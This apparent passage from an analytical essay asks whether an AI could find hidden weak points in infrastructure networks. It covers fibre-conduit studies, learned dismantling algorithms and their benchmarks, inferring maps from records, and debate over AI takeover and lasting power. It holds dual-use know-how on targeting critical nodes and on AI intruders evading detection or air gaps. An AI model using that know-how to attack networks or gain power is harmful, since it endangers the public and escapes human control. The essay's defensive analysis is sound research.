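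Another limit, more important for networks, is that RAND's instructions and the time available kept it from considering new information that someone might create by combining sources. There are nearly 200,000 ways to pair 629 datasets, and many more ways to combine three or more. Gorman's work and the conduit study both depended on combining sources. A provider's published map, a railway permit and a lease may each show nothing sensitive, but together they can show that several companies' cables run through one trench.

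RAND's result is therefore compatible with these studies. It is good evidence that single federal datasets rarely gave attackers much new information, but it cannot show how much an outsider could learn about a network from all public sources together, or how that compares with what the owner knows.

### What insiders can do that outsiders cannot

Owners still start with large advantages, including purchase records, contracts, engineering drawings and the people who installed the equipment. Durairajan and colleagues had to infer from a county filing or a press release what a provider could look up in its own files. Owners can also send someone to inspect a site when public records disagree or are out of date, instead of having to look for another record as an outsider would.

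Legal access also helps defenders learn about their networks. An owner can question suppliers, include a right to information in a contract, and ask a landlord which other companies use a cable entrance. A regulator can require several companies to report to it, which is one way around their reluctance to show each other their maps.

Owners can also test their beliefs about a network by switching off a component at a quiet hour, seeing what stops working and switching it on again. An attacker who tried this would risk alerting the owner and prompting repairs. The exercise planned by the financial companies was a test of this sort, although a simulated attack can reveal only the dependencies that its designers build in or that participants happen to mention.

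Testing every single failure in a set of 542 conduits would take 542 tests, and testing every pair would take 146,611. No operator could interrupt service that often, so owners have to calculate the effects of paired failures from a map, which may be wrong. The earlier finding that some pairs of power lines cause far more damage when they fail together than when they fail separately suggests that paired failures matter.

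All three advantages also weaken where the owner's control ends. A bank can inspect its own building but not its telephone company's trenches, and the telephone company may itself lease space in trenches it doesn't own. Most models treat the defender as a single player with a single map, but a national fibre network has many owners, each with an accurate map of its own part and an incomplete map of the rest. An outsider who collects information from all of them may know each part less well than its owner does, but know better than any owner how the parts connect.

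### Secret hubs and unnoticed hubs

A hub can be missing from an attacker's map because its owner is hiding it, or because nobody has realised how important it is. These cases are the same in the simulations described earlier, where only the attacker's knowledge of the hub matters, but they are very different for a defender.

An owner who keeps a hub secret can still guard it, keep spare parts and prepare another route. Nobody takes these precautions for an unnoticed hub, so an accident can do as much damage as an attack. Nobody has asked its neighbours to keep quiet or removed its leases from public files either, so it remains hidden only until someone puts the records together.

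An organisation may not notice a hub it depends on, even if another organisation knows about it. The owner of the cable with 25 providers probably knew how many shared it, but the financial executives did not. One practical test of whether people knew about a hub is whether they change their plans when told about it. The executives did, which suggests that they had not been keeping quiet about a weakness they already knew. Gorman's work was shown privately to utilities and financial companies, which, according to CNN, then refused to discuss it for fear of drawing attention to weak points.

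Whether publishing a weakness does more harm than good also depends on whether the owner already knew about it. Suppose, for illustration, that publicity raises a hub's yearly chance of a successful attack from 1% to 5%. An owner who first learns about the hub from the publicity takes three years to build an alternative. An owner who was keeping the hub secret has already decided to live with the risk, so publicity does not lead to repairs.

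| Case | Chance of a successful attack within 20 years |
|---|---|
| Secret hub, no publicity | 18% |
| Secret hub, published | 64% |
| Unnoticed hub, nobody finds out | 18% |
| Unnoticed hub, published | 14% |
| Unnoticed hub, owner told privately | 3% |

In this example, telling the owner privately is best, which is roughly what happened with Gorman's more sensitive material. Compared with saying nothing, publishing the secret hub is much worse, while publishing the unnoticed one is slightly better if repairs take less than about four years. New conduits can take a long time to build.

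Private warnings work only if the owner acts on them. Michael Vatis, the first director of the US National Infrastructure Protection Center, told CNN that companies and the government often take a long time to act after they realise there is a problem, and need something to push them. With the numbers above, a private warning is better than publication unless the owner takes more than about 15 years to fix the problem. If publicity raises the yearly risk to only 2%, the break-even delay falls to about six years.

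## Whether an AI could find weak points that defenders miss

Sean Gorman used public records to find shared cables whose importance had escaped the companies relying on them. An AI that could read far more records than any person might find many more such weak points. Whether this would give its owner, or the AI itself, a lasting advantage over everyone else depends on four claims:

1. Networks have important weak points that their defenders have not noticed.
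2. An AI could get the data that reveals them.
3. Defenders with similar tools would not find and fix them first.
4. Exploiting them would bring lasting power, and not just a disruption that people later repair.

The fibre studies support the claim about unnoticed weak points, at least where many organisations share a network. The other three claims are harder to settle.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has given general reasons to expect such an advantage. He lists "cognitive superpowers" that an advanced AI might develop, including hacking and "strategizing", the ability to make long-term plans for distant goals. Hacking would give the AI access to records that network owners keep private, and strategizing would let it use them to gain power.

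In the 2022 essay *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman accept only part of Bostrom's list. They expect AI to overtake people at hacking within a few decades, but doubt that better long-term planning would bring much advantage. Weisiger (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about war in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*. Their objections mainly concern the claims about defenders and lasting power. Research on networks is more relevant to whether an AI could find the weak points at all.

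### Choosing targets on a complete map

An attacker with a complete map still has to choose which nodes to remove. Nobody can work out the best choice exactly for a large network, so an AI might gain an advantage by finding better approximations than people have devised.

FINDER, the neural network that Yeung and colleagues tested on criminal networks, was trained by reinforcement learning on artificial networks of 30 to 50 nodes. It removed nodes one at a time and received a larger reward the more each removal reduced the network's connectivity.

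FINDER gives every node a list of numbers, then repeatedly updates each node's list using its neighbours' lists. After three updates, a node's list can reflect anything up to three steps away. FINDER then uses the lists to estimate the total reward from removing each node, including the reward from later removals. It can therefore choose a node whose loss does little damage at first but makes the network easier to split later.

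In *Machine learning dismantling and early-warning signals of disintegration in complex systems*, Grassia, De Domenico and Mangioni (2021) instead trained a neural network called GDM on many small networks for which they had worked out the best set of nodes to remove. GDM learned to estimate the probability that a node belongs to such a set. On average, it beat the conventional methods they tried. Ren and colleagues' cost-aware method, described earlier, was less effective than GDM, leaving an area under the damage curve about 12% larger.

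GDM starts with features that people chose, such as a node's degree and how many of its neighbours are linked to each other. In *Learning Network Dismantling without Handcrafted Inputs*, Tian, Ferraro and colleagues (2025) built MIND, which starts with identical numbers for every node. They trained it on 10,000 artificial networks of 100 to 200 nodes, many of which they had rewired to make them more varied without changing any node's degree. Training on the rewired networks reduced the area under the curve on a map of Californian roads by more than 80%, compared with training on the original networks.

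In these tests on real networks, MIND had the best average result. The area was about 4% larger for GDM and about 8% larger for Explosive Immunization, a conventional method. But on technological networks, Explosive Immunization and the method from Ren and colleagues both did slightly better than MIND. Tian and colleagues suggest that this is because some of these networks are very spread out and MIND's updates carry information only a limited distance. The maps of the European and North American power grids, for example, are more than 100 steps across.

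### Learned and conventional methods on the same networks

Each of these teams chose its own test networks and rival methods, so their results are hard to compare. In *NETBREAKER*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) ran 18 conventional methods and 12 learned ones on the same 185 networks, ranging from 14 nodes to 1.69 million. They counted how many nodes each method had to remove before the largest remaining piece held at most 10% of the original network. The table shows some of the results.

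| Method | Type | Median share of nodes removed | Networks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal | Conventional | 77% | 100% |
| Degree, ranked once | Conventional | 20% | 100% |
| Degree, re-ranked as nodes go | Conventional | 16% | 100% |
| Explosive Immunization | Conventional | 12% | 99.5% |
| CoreHD | Conventional | 11% | 100% |
| FINDER | Learned | 15% | 100% |
| GDM | Learned | 16% | 92% |
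| MIND | Learned | 15% | 85% |
| LLM4CN | Learned | 20% | 55% |

The medians cover only the networks that each method completed, so methods that failed on large networks may look better than they are. A version of Stable-AGDM that puts back nodes it did not need to remove had the lowest median of the learned methods, 11%, but it completed only 91% of the networks. FINDER was the only learned method to complete them all.

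Yang and colleagues concluded that learned methods do not yet consistently outperform strong conventional ones. The leading conventional methods also needed less computing. CoreHD had a median running time of under two seconds, while LLM4CN, which uses a large language model, took a median of 4,676 seconds and did no better than a simple ranking by degree. Changjun Fan, the lead developer of FINDER, helped build the benchmark, so the result did not come only from researchers with competing methods.

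The benchmark also reversed an earlier finding. The area under the curve, measured up to the 10% target, was about a third larger for GDM than for Ren and colleagues' method. The results evidently depend a good deal on the choice of test networks and stopping point.

CoreHD follows a short set of rules. It repeatedly sets aside nodes with only one link until each remaining node has at least two links to other remaining nodes. It then removes the best-connected node in this core, updates the core and continues until it is empty. The rest of the network now has no loops, so removing a few more nodes breaks it up. Finally, CoreHD puts back nodes it did not need to remove.

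CoreHD avoids wasting removals on hubs that connect little else. If a hub has 40 links, 30 of them to nodes with no other connection, CoreHD would count at most ten of those links.

People are also still improving the theory. In *Criticality and universality in network dismantling*, Cirigliano, Castellano and colleagues (2026) derived a score for each link and proved that removing the highest-scoring link reduces their measure of robustness more than removing any other single link. Repeatedly removing the highest-scoring link is not always the best overall plan, but the rule needs no training. The paper also describes CoreHD as one of the simplest and most effective methods for removing nodes.

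The table also shows that removing nodes in order of a single degree ranking, rather than at random, lowers the share of nodes removed from 77% to 20%. This is 86% of the improvement from random removal to CoreHD. An attacker with a complete map therefore gets most of the advantage without any sophisticated method. Defenders can also run CoreHD on their own networks.

These results cover only specialised programs. A more capable AI might invent a better method or choose the best existing one for each network. The benchmark also treats all nodes as equally hard to remove and measures only connectivity, so it does not show whether an AI would be better at finding the easily removed connectors or the cascading power failures described earlier.

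### Networks that depend on each other

Learned methods look stronger on interdependent networks, where a node needs working connections in more than one network. Suppose six sites each need both power and communications. Power lines connect them in a ring, 1–2–3–4–5–6–1, and communication cables connect them in a chain, 1–4–2–5–3–6.

Removing site 2, 3, 4 or 5 leaves no two sites connected in both the power and cable networks, while removing site 1 or 6 leaves the other five connected in both. On the power map alone, all six sites look equally important. If site 2 is removed, for example, power lines still connect the other five, but the cables split them into one group of sites 3, 5 and 6 and another of sites 1 and 4. Site 3 has no power link to site 5 or 6, and without site 3, those two have no cable link to each other. Sites 1 and 4 have no power line between them.

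Gu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep-learning-aided dismantling of interdependent networks*, trained a system called MultiDismantler on more than 20,000 artificial pairs of networks with 30 to 50 nodes. On small networks, its order of removals matched the best order found by checking every possibility. On nine real networks, it beat the next best method by about 10% on one measure when nodes with more links took more effort to remove. When every node took the same effort to remove, it needed about 7% less effort to break up the networks.

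The comparison favours MultiDismantler because the other methods were designed for single networks. Gu and colleagues ran them on each network separately and used the higher of each node's two scores, since they knew of no method designed for interdependent networks. A conventional method of that kind might perform as well as MultiDismantler. Even so, an AI could plausibly find weak points that defenders miss in the dependencies between networks, because different organisations often run the networks and possibly neither has a map of both.

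### Building the map

The benchmark and the other tests of learned methods described above start from complete maps, so they do not show whether an AI could build one. FINDER can choose only among the nodes in the map it is given, and when Yeung and colleagues gave it incomplete criminal networks, its performance fell much as that of conventional methods did.

*Critical Nodes Identification in Complex Networks (2025)* lists AdaRisk, a learned method that looks for fragile nodes when the links are uncertain. Allowing for uncertain links is useful, but it does not reveal a hub that is missing from the map.

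Researchers also have to decide what belongs on a map. For example, Yeung and colleagues ask whether being arrested together is enough to count as a link between two people. They say that European systems for sharing police data focus on storing and exchanging records and neglect common rules for what counts as a contact. Writing in 2025, they also urge researchers to develop better ways, including deep learning, to infer networks from varied sources.

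An AI that extracts links from text must have a very low error rate, because most pairs of nodes are not linked. Suppose it reads documents about 1,000 companies, each of which deals with four others on average. There are 499,500 possible pairs but only 2,000 real links. If the AI finds 90% of the real links and wrongly reports a link for 1% of the other pairs, it lists 1,800 real links and about 4,975 false ones, so nearly three quarters of the links on its map are false.

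That map could still reveal a very large hub. If the errors are random, each company gains about ten false links and the map misses some real ones, so a company with 100 real links appears to have about 100, while one with four appears to have about 14. But a company with eight real links appears to have only about 17 on average, and nearly one time in five the map ranks it below a company with four. As in the earlier experiments with scattered link errors, false links do the most harm where no node has far more links than the rest.

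Errors in text are unlikely to be random, however. Prominent companies appear in more documents, and people who want to stay hidden try to appear in none. A careless program may also record a company with 100 links as five ordinary companies with 20 links each if the company appears under five names. Treating two companies with similar names as one can create a false hub.

An AI might also find weak points that others have missed by correctly matching names and places across records, much as researchers found the shared trenches in the fibre study. If comparing two datasets took ten minutes, a person would need about 16 working years to compare every pair of the 629 datasets that RAND rated. A thousand copies of an AI working at the same speed would need 33 hours.

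The AI in this example could be no cleverer than a person, as long as running many copies is affordable. It would still need access to the records, and many comparisons would turn up nothing. But the example shows why RAND's finding that single datasets revealed little may be less reassuring when combining them is inexpensive.

### Exploring from inside

An AI inside a network could also build a map as it went, learning each node's neighbours when it reached that node. Many copies of it could explore different parts and combine what they found, which the attackers in the sampling model described earlier never do.

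In some networks, greater intelligence does not help an attacker find a hub. An AI, like a person, would need on the order of 1,000 steps to find the hub that Borgs and colleagues hid in a tree of a million nodes, because nothing visible along the way shows which branch leads to it. An AI could take the steps faster or divide them among copies, but better reasoning would not reduce the number of steps.

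Each step also gives defenders a chance to notice. If they detect one step in 1,000, an intruder who needs 50 steps has about a 5% chance of being caught, and one who needs 1,000 steps has a 63% chance. Dividing the work among copies of the AI saves time but does not reduce the total number of steps. An arrangement that gives no clues about where the important nodes are can therefore protect a network even against a much faster searcher.

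Weisiger considers cyber conflict the most plausible area in which an AI could significantly outperform people, because it might be far better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. But he argues that existing precautions would limit the damage. For example, he says an AI would have no reliable way around air gapping, which means keeping a critical system physically separate from other networks.

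That protection depends on the system really being separate. Joyce's remarks about intruders suggest that an owner's records may not show every device on a network, and someone may have connected a system that the plans show as isolated. An AI intruder could find and exploit that connection, although an owner who checked could find it too.

### Where a better map would probably help most

None of the studies described here measures how much an AI's map would improve an attack. The table contains inferences from the earlier results on incomplete maps.

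| Situation | Likely benefit of a better map | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Very large hubs, all on the map | Small | Even with many wrong links, the hubs stay near the top of the ranking |
| A very large hub missing from the map | Large | A single missing hub can hold a network together |
| Decentralised network with unknown members | Gradual, with a nearly complete map needed to break it up | Unknown members may have enough links to stay connected |
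| Networks that depend on each other | Possibly large | The critical nodes may look ordinary on each separate map |

A moderately better map may not be enough to break up a network. By the hidden-share test described earlier, a random 5% of the 'Ndrangheta network's members could still be connected after police removed everyone else. Raising the share of members an attacker knows from 80% to 90% would make an attack more effective but still leave enough people to form a connected group. An attacker might have to know more than 95% of the members to prevent this.

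The 'Ndrangheta network is also hard to break up even with a complete map, so the networks where a better map helps an attacker most are not always the ones an attack would damage most. An attacker would probably benefit most from a network that depends on a few very important nodes that both outsiders and defenders have missed. Once someone finds those nodes, further mapping adds little.

An AI could help find weak points by estimating the effect of removing each part of a network, for example by combining a map of a power grid with data on demand and line capacity. But that data is usually harder to get than a list of connections, and it changes over time.

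### Whether defenders would find the weak points first

Barak and Edelman argue that humans competing against an AI would have AI tools too. They imagine a company with a human chief executive and AI engineers competing with another run entirely by AI. Both companies can use AI for technical work, so the second has an important advantage only if AI is much better than humans at setting long-term strategy.

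Their distinction between short-term and long-term tasks is useful here. A short-term task produces something that people can judge on its own merits, such as a piece of software or a bridge design. Finding a shared trench is a short-term task. If an AI reports that four supposedly separate cables run through the same trench, an engineer can check the records or inspect the site, so the owner does not have to trust the AI's judgement about anything else.

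However, defenders must also repair the weak points they find. Suppose an attacker takes two years on average to find a particular weak point and has the same chance of finding it in any given week. The table shows the probability that the defender finds and repairs it before the attacker finds it.

| Defender's search speed | Repair takes one month | Repair takes two years |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the attacker's | 48% | 18% |
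| Three times as fast | 72% | 28% |
| Ten times as fast | 87% | 33% |

If a repair takes two years, the attacker still finds the weak point before it is fixed two times out of three, even when the defender searches ten times as fast. Reducing the repair time to one month helps more than searching faster. AI tools may therefore do little for the owners of cables and other equipment that takes years to replace, unless the tools also find temporary solutions, such as rerouting traffic through existing trenches, as Durairajan and colleagues suggested.

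The attacker's chances also depend on how many particular networks it needs. Suppose that each of 100 network operators has a 90% chance of winning this race, independently of the others. An attacker who needs only one weak point, in any network, is almost certain to find it. An attacker who needs a weak point in each of five particular networks has only a one in 100,000 chance. If all the operators use the same AI tool, though, their outcomes will not be independent, because they may all miss the same problems.

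Defenders can use dismantling programs themselves, treating the nodes that a program would remove first as candidates for extra protection, spare equipment or alternative routes. Gu and colleagues used MultiDismantler to design ways of delaying cascading failures in interdependent infrastructure and found that it outperformed methods adapted from single networks.

Grassia and colleagues also used GDM to warn of an approaching collapse. They simulated an attack to find a set of nodes whose removal would break up the network, and added up GDM's scores for those nodes. If that total is 8 and the nodes that have already failed have a combined score of 4, the warning level is 4/8, or 50%. The level cannot exceed 100%.

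The warning level can give earlier notice than the size of the largest connected piece. In one example, several bridge nodes connect two tightly linked groups. After 16 removals, the largest piece still contains more than 80% of the nodes, but losing a few more bridges would split the network in two. The warning level rises quickly as the bridges fail, and stays low when the same number of unimportant nodes fail.

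The warning system depends on the same map as the attack. A hub that nobody has recorded has no score, so its failure would not raise the warning level. Defenders would also have to share information about networks that depend on each other, which many have commercial reasons to avoid. A regulator might therefore benefit more from such a tool than any one company would.

### From a disruption to lasting power

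An AI that found an important weak point before defenders did might be able to break a network without being able to control it. As the earlier section on damage showed, these are different abilities, and people can repair or reorganise what an attacker disrupts. To gain lasting power, the AI would also have to anticipate what governments, companies and the public would do next.

Barak and Edelman argue that planning ability brings diminishing returns in a world where many people react to each other unpredictably, because small errors in a forecast grow. Beyond some point, even a very capable planner can do no better than a simple rule of thumb. A chess program can calculate many moves ahead because it knows all the pieces and rules, whereas a plan to control a country has no fixed set of possibilities.

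Barak and Edelman also cite Swedish army test scores. Chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average and doctors about 1.2, yet the executives earned about three times as much. Barak and Edelman take this as a sign that the abilities these tests measure are not what matters most in jobs involving long-term decisions. This is weak evidence about AI, because pay depends on many things and the differences among these men are tiny compared with those Bostrom has in mind.

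The argument from unpredictability applies better to using a weak point than to finding one. An AI can discover a shared trench in old records without predicting anything. Predicting how a government would respond to losing the trench is a different problem. So Barak and Edelman could be right about strategy even if an AI were far better than people at finding hidden dependencies.

They also wrote that reinforcement learning had had very limited success outside games and simple settings, which is out of date now that AI companies use it widely to train language models. They claimed only that making and carrying out long-term plans would not be where an AI had its greatest advantage, not that an AI could never do it.

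Weisiger adds that opponents can choose their actions at random. In the hide-and-seek game described earlier, a more intelligent seeker would have no better chance of catching a leader who picks a position in a ring at random, because there is no pattern to discover.

Weisiger's historical example is Germany's defeat of France in 1940, which relied on deceiving the French and British about where the main attack would come. If their generals had understood the plan sooner, they might have cut off the attacking army. He argues that an AI might have identified the plan as the best gamble available, but that it would still have been a gamble. He also expects a new military AI to have unexpected weaknesses that its opponents could exploit.

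An AI's speed might matter even if brilliant plans do not. Weisiger accepts that an AI acting faster than people could give its owner a significant military advantage, especially over countries whose forces were unprepared. But he notes that both sides in Ukraine have responded to drones with jamming and nets, and he expects other technologies to provoke similar responses. He also thinks the supply of replacement equipment would limit what even a very fast AI could do.

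Military success would also not guarantee political control. The United States had far greater military power than its opponents in Afghanistan and Iraq but could not impose the governments it wanted. Weisiger thinks AI-written propaganda might even strengthen resistance if people came to suspect that any message favouring the occupier was fake. Nuclear weapons would also remain a deterrent, since a country could safely attack only if it were almost certain of destroying all of its opponent's nuclear weapons.

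Weisiger's essay applies general lessons from past wars to a technology that does not yet exist in the form he discusses, and he says he cannot judge how soon it might. Past wars are a weaker guide if an AI could attack many countries' infrastructure at once, or if it already had some control over the systems people would use to respond. An attacker with those advantages would not need to predict every reaction, and its knowledge of hidden weak points in a network would be only part of its power.

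An attacker who relied only on hidden weak points would also use them up. Attacking an unnoticed hub shows its owner that it matters, and may prompt others to look for similar problems. To keep a network out of action, the attacker would have to find each new weak point before the owners repaired the damage from the last attack.
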